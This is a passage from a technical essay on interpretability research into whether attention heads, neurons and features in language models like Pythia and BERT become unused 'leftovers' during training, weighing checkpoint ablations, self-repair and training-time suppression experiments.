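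This is good evidence of past usefulness and present disuse on one task. But nobody tested whether the three heads act as backups, and an attention sink may be useful for something other than induction. The case suggests that researchers should treat a surviving signature as one reason to examine a component, and also examine components whose signature and effect have both collapsed. Examining only components that keep their signature finds the leftovers most likely to mislead an observer, which are not necessarily the most common.

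A head that has lost its earlier pattern isn't necessarily unused either. The OLMoE heads that switched from induction to detecting repeated tokens still mattered at the end of training.

### When a function moves to other heads

A network can keep the same method while changing the heads that carry it out. Tigges and colleagues showed this for the Mary and John task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first found that the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M follows much the same steps as the one in GPT-2 small.

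They then tested each step at many checkpoints with path patching, which replaces the signal along chosen connections only. Each step's score is the effect of replacing the signal from the heads they had identified, divided by the effect of replacing it from every component that could have supplied it. If the identified heads account for 1.4 of a total effect of 2.0 (invented figures), the score is 70%. The scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, even as individual heads dropped out and others replaced them. In Pythia-160M, for example, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that behaviour late in training, and another head began doing it at almost the same time.

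Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed such changes with ablations, in one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. The models had to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The agreement gap is the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. From this they calculated how much the model needs a component:

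necessity = (intact gap − gap after mean ablation) / intact gap

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the gap was 3.48 with the model intact and 1.15 after ablating one head in layer 13, so the head's necessity was 2.33/3.48, or 67%. They also measured sufficiency. To do this, they gave a component the activity it would have if the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse, then divided the resulting shift in the model's preference by the shift from changing the subject itself.

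All 11 models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. Median accuracy in the ten smaller models was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. The heads responsible for agreement kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. One of the layer-15 heads kept a smaller role, while the other lost most of its influence. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

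The layer-15 head that lost its influence is a promising candidate for a leftover. To be sure, a researcher would have to check whether it still attends to the subject, and whether it matters when the layer-13 head is removed. The layer-15 head comes later in the network, so it could respond to that loss and might be a backup. The researcher would also have to test it on other text, because a head can leave one circuit when it takes on another job, as induction heads seem to do when they become function-vector heads.

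Comparing neurons across checkpoints requires similar care. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much they support agreement, then found the smallest top-ranked group with at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. These groups generally shrank during training, but not steadily. In Pythia-1B, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The researchers tested only group sizes that were powers of two and estimated the sizes in between. In two of the smaller models, the group grew sharply again when the training loss spiked, at steps 83,000 and 123,000.

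A neuron that leaves the group isn't necessarily a leftover, because it may still contribute to the other half of the effect or rejoin later. Yao and colleagues suggest that the broad early circuit served as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they don't test this.

### Old features that still do work

A component that formed very early in training can still be essential. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) traced features instead of heads at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint and in each of four layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a short list of active features (here 32 at a time). They treated features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

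A feature counted as persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start of training. The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. At step 1,000, when the models were still poor at predicting text, 73% of these features already existed in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one.

The researchers then replaced all the persistent features with their averages, in all four layers at once, and measured the rise in loss. For comparison, they did the same with similar numbers of other features, some narrow and some equally broad but with shorter histories. A broad feature is one that is active wherever many narrower features are. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets.

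| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, with shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the old features clearly mattered more than either comparison group. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the two broad groups overlap, so it is less certain that a long history makes features matter more. Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow ones in either model. Someone who ablated only single features could therefore have dismissed the most important group.

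In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 persistent features with no clear meaning raised the loss by 0.91. Many of these respond to damaged characters and fragments of text encoding. Removing the other 32 persistent features, which respond to recognisable things such as word endings or "however" at the start of a sentence, raised the loss by only 0.001.

These 32 features partly fit the profile of a leftover, because they kept responding to the same text through most of training and had almost no measurable effect at the end. But Stecher and colleagues tracked the damage from ablation across training only for the persistent features as a whole, so the 32 may never have mattered. The interval for their effect, −0.31 to 0.17, is also wide enough to include a useful contribution.

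Language models also learn early to predict the next token from the current token alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found small sets of weights in fully trained language models that make such predictions, and removing those weights badly damages the models. More sophisticated predictions evidently build on the simple ones instead of replacing them, so here too an ability's early appearance is not a sign of disuse.

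### Choosing which components to follow

Many studies pick components in the finished network and trace them back through earlier checkpoints. This works for explaining how an important head arose, but it is a poor way to find leftovers. Picking the heads with the largest final ablation effects excludes every leftover. Picking heads by their final signature includes leftovers that kept it but misses those that lost it, like the three heads in Pythia-1B. It is safer to screen all the heads afresh at each checkpoint.

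Working forward from early checkpoints is no easier, because a head that will become important may not stand out beforehand. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In each model, Li took the head that ended up attending most reliably to the previous token and tested whether its weights had distinguished it from other heads before it began to do this. Li measured how strongly the weights use the model's encoding of position to treat earlier and later tokens differently.

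At step 512, when the previous-token pattern was only partly formed, the future head ranked at the 3rd or 4th percentile in its model on this measure. By step 1,000, it was at the 90th percentile or higher, and its score for attending to the previous token had jumped from 0.37 to 0.95. Li preregistered the question and reports a negative answer. The signature and the behaviour appeared together, to within the spacing of the checkpoints.

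Stecher and colleagues had more success predicting which features would persist. Their predictor, which used activity at step 1,000, ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80% of the time. But persistent features were so rare that only 4 of its 37 top picks in Pythia-160M were right. That is about nine times better than chance but still far too unreliable for choosing which features to follow.

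### Small denominators and chance peaks

Dividing an ablation effect by the network's ability makes checkpoints easier to compare, but the ratio is misleading when that ability is close to zero. Suppose the agreement gap is 0.02 early in training, and ablating a head lowers it by 0.03. The head's necessity is then 150%. If ablating the head lowers the final gap of 3.48 by the same 0.03, its necessity is 0.9%. The head appears to have gone from crucial to useless, although its measured effect is unchanged and may be noise at both checkpoints.

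In the agreement task, the models chose the singular verb at steps 256 and 512 whatever the subject was, so any gap averaged over singular and plural subjects is a poor measure of agreement at those steps. From step 2,000 onwards, the typical gap was above 3, and comparisons are much safer. Tigges and colleagues likewise warn that the circuits they found at checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

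The same problem can exaggerate differences between components. Stecher and colleagues say that removing persistent features in Pythia-160M does about 91 times as much damage as removing narrow ones. That ratio is uninformative because it divides 0.90 by 0.01, the size of a negative effect whose interval includes zero, but the difference of about 0.9 nats is still useful. Researchers can avoid such errors by reporting the effects without dividing them and starting the comparison at a checkpoint where the network can do the task.

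Noise can also make a head's effect appear to rise and fall. Suppose a head has no effect at any checkpoint, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 154 measurements will average about 0.027. In a model with 384 such heads, the highest measurement overall will probably exceed 0.04. If a researcher selects the tallest peaks, most will appear to have faded by the end. Researchers can guard against this by locating each peak with one set of test inputs and measuring its height with another.

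### A falling effect can mean that a backup has formed

Self-repair may be the most serious source of false alarms, because it can make a part that is still in use meet both conditions of the rule. Suppose a head directly adds 0.80 to the right answer's score throughout training and keeps the same attention pattern. When the head is ablated at step 2,000, the rest of the network compensates for 0.05 of that loss. By the end of training, backups have formed and compensate for 0.75.

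| Training step | Direct contribution | Made up by other components | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

This head still supplies as much of the answer as it ever did. The rule would flag it anyway, because its effect has fallen by more than 90% and its signature is intact.

There is some reason to expect this in practice. Self-repair of one name-mover head grew while researchers trained GPT-2 small further on the Mary and John task. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair could help explain why performance stays stable while heads change, but they didn't test this idea.

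Singh and colleagues saw the effect of such redundancy in their toy network, although they trained it without dropout. All eight second-layer heads had some induction pattern. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 to 2 points, and ablating any other single head made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Single ablations of the finished network would make seven heads with an induction pattern look unused. Ablating all heads but one was much more informative, since the accuracy a head achieved alone closely matched the strength of its pattern.

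For a flagged head, a researcher can repeat the ablation at the old and new checkpoints while holding later components at the outputs they produce in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues held later components fixed this way in finished Pythia models. In the invented example, the effect would be 0.80 at both checkpoints, and the head would no longer be flagged. If the effect still falls to zero, a growing backup is not a good explanation for the drop.

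Even a flag that survives this test describes what happened in one training run without explaining it. Singh and colleagues point out that ablation shows what a component does at a given checkpoint, while the sequence of results across checkpoints is only a correlation. Li similarly warns that severe damage from ablating a component in a finished network doesn't prove that training needed the component to produce that network.

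### Costs and missing checkpoints

Testing every head at every checkpoint requires many ablations. Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads and 154 public checkpoints, so ablating each head once at each checkpoint takes 59,136 runs through the test inputs. Ablating every pair of heads at each checkpoint, to look for backups, would take about 11 million. Using several tasks or replacement values multiplies these totals.

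Researchers save computation by estimating effects first. Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, a method that takes the same number of passes through the model however many connections it has. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved 80% of performance. The tests of the Mary and John circuit took more computation, so they used about a third of the checkpoints in all but the smallest model. They still left the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of the circuit search because of the computation required. Someone looking for leftovers could use gradients to shortlist components at each checkpoint and ablate only those, but might miss some whose effects the gradients estimate badly.

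Checkpoints also have to be close together during the period when a component is useful. Pythia's checkpoints are at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The previous-token heads that Li studied formed mostly between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no public checkpoints. A component that was useful only during that interval would look as if it had never been used.

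Pythia-1B's first trained checkpoint comes after about 2 million tokens, but OLMo-1B's comes after 2 billion and OLMoE's after 20 billion. OLMoE had induction heads by then, so nobody can use its public checkpoints to see what those heads replaced.

There is even less evidence from larger models. Olsson and colleagues had 14 checkpoints of their 13-billion-parameter model and could not ablate all its heads. Most large models have also been trained only once. Pythia-410M is an exception, with ten training runs, but its leading heads differed from run to run. A head flagged in one run therefore has no obvious counterpart in another, although researchers can compare how often similar flags appear in each run.

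## Can changing the training run confirm that a part is left over?

Changing the training run can give stronger evidence that a part is left over than checkpoints can, but that evidence is mostly about what training requires and only indirectly about one part of one network. Checkpoints may show a structure and an ability appearing together when both had some other cause. Induction heads form at about the time few-shot learning begins, and Olsson and colleagues argued that they play a major role in in-context learning well beyond literal copying. But Şahin and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters with little incentive to copy, and both still learned few-shot tasks. The larger one averaged 25.2% on tasks that need more than copying, against 23.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. Checkpoints of the ordinary model could not have shown that few-shot learning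 can develop with little incentive to copy, because its copying and few-shot abilities grew in the same run.

### What early and late suppression would mean

Researchers can suppress a structure during part of training and compare the result with a run without suppression. Early suppression starts at the beginning and stops partway, so the structure may still form later. Late suppression starts after the structure has formed and continues until training ends.

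| Harm from early suppression | Harm from late suppression | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The network needed the structure for learning but not afterwards |
| Yes | Yes | The network still uses the structure |
| No | Yes | The network uses the structure but can also build it late |
| No | No | The structure is a by-product, or the network can easily replace it |

Suppressing a leftover that training needed would do harm only if it happened early. But suppressing a leftover may also do no lasting harm, whether early or late. Suppose a structure lowers the loss at step 2,000, but a network trained without it finds another method and reaches the same loss by the end. The final losses would match even though the structure was useful earlier. Image classifiers recovered in this way when Ranadive and colleagues lifted their penalty on selectivity after four epochs. Measuring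 the loss during suppression as well as at the end would help distinguish such a structure from a by-product, whose suppression should not affect the loss at any stage.

Late suppression can also make a structure look idle when it was in use. After an ablation the weights stay fixed, but after late suppression begins, training continues and can build a substitute. If the final loss is no worse, the network can do without the structure, but it may have been using it when the suppression began. A temporary rise in the loss at that point would suggest that the structure was in use.

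### Syntactic attention in masked language models

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) applied this kind of test to BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads link words that depend on each other grammatically, such as an adjective and its noun, a pattern the paper calls syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training, this structure appeared abruptly as the loss fell steeply, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and accuracy on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. The grammar test checks, for example, whether the model prefers "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 50%.

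To find out whether the attention structure mattered for grammar, they added a term to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

For each linked pair, the added term uses the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds, after 100,000 steps. The last column is each model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on those tasks.

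| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Ordinary models beat guessing on grammar by 24 points, and permanently suppressing the structure removed 7 of them. It also prevented the sudden jump in grammar accuracy. Promoting the structure did not improve grammar accuracy and made the models much worse at predicting words, so the structure seems to help only up to a point.

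Briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training slightly improved the loss, though the advantage stopped being significant with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that suppression gives the model time to learn a competing strategy that relies more on distant words. A model under suppression begins to learn this strategy at around step 6,000. When they lifted the penalty well before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they kept the penalty on for much longer, its usual spike never came.

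Lifting the penalty while the competing strategy was taking hold produced the worst models. Changing the training loss at a bad moment can therefore cause some harm, whatever the structure is. Anyone who tested lifting the penalty at only one point in training could mistake that harm for evidence that the network needed the structure.

These experiments don't settle whether syntactic attention is a leftover in the finished model, because none of them suppressed it only late in training. The 3,000-step suppression ended long before the structure normally appears. Permanent suppression covered both the learning of grammar and its later use, so the harm might come from disrupting either. A run that suppressed the structure only after step 50,000, say, would help. Chen and colleagues mention that a structure could become vestigial and still be so entangled with other parts that removing it from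 the finished network does damage.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than its target. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and models trained with the penalty paid less attention to nearby words in general. These models could have done worse on grammar because they used local context less. Chen and colleagues accept that the true cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

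Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a similar penalty to study how well a model's predictions match human reading times. The match improves early in training and then often worsens at about the time specialised heads form. After correction for the number of tests, ablating heads one at a time did not reliably show that the specialised heads caused the decline. Yet suppressing syntactic attention throughout the training of two-layer models tended to improve the final match. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns next, an effect that ablating the finished heads would not detect. However, the penalty acts on every head at once, so the single ablations may have missed an effect that several heads share.

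### Fading out a built-in aid

A structure can be necessary or removable depending on how training treats it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, gave small transformers a positional aid that adjusts how much each token attends to others at various distances:

attention score = usual score + gate × positional bias

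The model learns the bias for each distance. Each head has its own gate, which runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). In the main task, the model reads key-value pairs and must give the value that goes with one of the keys. The main model has two layers and about 35,000 parameters.

When training could set the gates freely, the models reached 77.2% accuracy with the aid on. Switching the aid off after training lowered accuracy to 9.5%, about as low as in models that never had it. The researchers then compared other treatments, using five seeds for each. The ± figures show the variation across seeds.

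| Treatment of the aid during training | Accuracy with the aid off |
|---|---|
| Gates left free | 9.5% ± 0.9 |
| Off throughout | 9.1% ± 1.2 |
| Half strength until step 600, then faded out over 450 steps | 73.4% ± 2.8 |
| Switched off abruptly at step 600 | 9.7% ± 2.0 |
| Switched off abruptly at step 1,050 | 29.3% ± 12.8 |
| Gates left free, then off for 2,550 extra steps | 17.8% ± 3.5 |

The faded models also trained for 2,550 steps without the aid, so training without it doesn't explain their success. Starting the fade anywhere from step 400 to step 800 gave similar results. Several smooth schedules worked, but turning the aid down in two jumps gave only 21.2% across three seeds. In a larger model with about 265,000 parameters, the gradual fade reached 73.1%, also across three seeds.

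The abrupt removals suggest that the model still needs the aid, but the gradual fade suggests that it needs the aid to learn and not afterwards. If abruptly suppressing a suspected leftover late in training harms the network, the harm may therefore mean only that the network had no easy way to adapt. A successful fade also does not show that the aid was unused when the fade began, since training may have built a replacement while the aid weakened.

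Measurements of individual heads fit that possibility. In all three runs that Yang and colleagues traced, the heads responsible for recall became important at step 1,200 and matched keys to values clearly at step 1,500, after the aid had gone. The exact timing is uncertain because the team measured the heads only every 300 steps.

A network can also come to depend on an aid that it didn't need to learn the task. When models had to infer a linear function from examples, those trained without the aid had a loss of 0.072. Models with free gates reached 0.066, but their loss rose to 0.130 when the researchers switched the aid off. Someone who saw only that rise might conclude that the task requires the aid.

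The experimenters designed this aid, whereas a leftover would arise in training. They also knew where it was and had a gate for turning it down. Researchers could scale down the output of an ordinary attention head in much the same way, but they would first have to find it, and its function might be spread over several heads. In addition, all the successful fades come from artificial tasks and very small models.

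### Comparing runs that differ by chance

If several training runs with different seeds already exist, researchers can compare them without training anything new. The runs end up with different amounts of a structure, and researchers can check whether the networks with more of it behave differently.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. They trained models with 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay, and repeated each with 15 combinations of random start and data order. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One checks that a string has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also checks that the brackets are properly nested. Strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, show which rule a model follows.

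Some models had heads whose attention on ordinary strings marked the places where nesting fails. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the revealing strings. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with one type of nesting-related head, this lowered accuracy under the nesting rule, as expected. In models with another type, accuracy rose, so those heads had been reducing it. A part can therefore reliably predict an ability across training runs without producing it.

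Comparing training runs can also make a needed part look left over. Chen and colleagues compared 25 existing BERT models trained with different seeds and found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar accuracy, although suppressing syntactic attention during training lowered that accuracy. All 25 models may have had enough syntactic attention that the differences between them didn't matter.

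Comparing runs with different settings can also provide evidence about leftovers. If weight decay removes unused parts, leftovers should be rarer in runs that use it. Li and colleagues found that the heads working against the nesting rule were more common with weight decay, so they rejected the idea that these heads were vestigial. They suspect a leftover in some one-layer models trained without weight decay. On the revealing strings, these models only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut too crude to explain their near-perfect accuracy on ordinary strings. Other one-layer models passed through a similar stage in training, and none of the one-layer models with weight decay ended up using the shortcut. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers didn't locate the parts responsible or ablate them at earlier checkpoints.

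### A retrained network is a different network

The main objection to altering the training run is that it produces a different network. A network trained under suppression may solve the task in another way, so its success is weak evidence about whether a given head in the original network was idle.

Şahin and colleagues ran into this problem before they settled on their final method. They first penalised the induction pattern itself. When they applied the penalty on random strings, the model kept the pattern on natural text. Applying it on natural text weakened the pattern everywhere, but the model could still copy because it learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of any head that developed a strong induction pattern, but a model with 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

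A component that researchers add can also take over work that other parts of the network would otherwise do. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying. In one test, they had 4 induction heads, against 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. This does not show that the induction heads in the ordinary models were idle.

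Biderman and colleagues draw a similar distinction for training data, between how a model would turn out if one reshuffled the data and retrained it, and how a particular example affected this particular model. Early suppression likewise tests whether training needs a kind of structure, but it can't test one particular head, because that head may never take on the same role in the new run.

The objection has less force when both runs start from the same checkpoint. Suppose a researcher suspects that a head was useful at step 2,000 and idle by step 50,000. They could make two copies of the network at each step, fix the head's output at its average in one copy, and continue training both on the same data. If the head is a leftover, fixing it at step 2,000 should raise the loss at once, even if the network later recovers, while fixing it at step 50,000 should make no difference at any point.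 If fixing it at step 50,000 briefly raises the loss before the network recovers, that would suggest the head was still in use and that training replaced it. Self-repair could still hide the initial rise, so the researcher would also need to check for backups. None of the studies described here ran both tests on the same head.

### What remains feasible for large models

Early suppression requires almost a full new training run. Şahin and colleagues used about 576 GPU-hours for each 1-billion-parameter model and 1,344 for each 2.8-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, three seeds each of an untouched run, an early suppression and a late suppression would take about 12,000 GPU-hours. Frontier models are far larger, so researchers would normally have to test early suppression in smaller models and assume the result carries over.

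Late suppression takes less compute because it can start from an existing checkpoint. Developers have already removed built-in parts this way. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) treats a model's position encoding, which tells it where each token is, as a temporary aid to training. In models with 500 million parameters, removing the encoding early led to worse predictions than removing it late. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports the same kind of removal in a model with 120 billion parameters, where the loss rose by about 0.12 nats and recovered quickly with further training. Both papers removed the encoding all at once, so abrupt removal doesn't always fail as it did in the small transformers. The temporary rise in loss suggests that the large model was still using the encoding and learned to replace it, so the encoding wasn't a leftover.

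Researchers could also change the data instead of penalising a structure. *Patterning* (2026) estimates how shifts in the training data would affect a model's internal structure, then reweights the data accordingly. In a small language model, this made the induction circuit form earlier or later, or prevented it from forming. The method does not directly constrain the network's solution, so it avoids some of the workarounds that penalties encourage. But reweighting the data also changes what else the model learns, and the published test did it only once, at the start of training. Late suppression would require reweighting the data partway through a run, which the paper leaves to future work.
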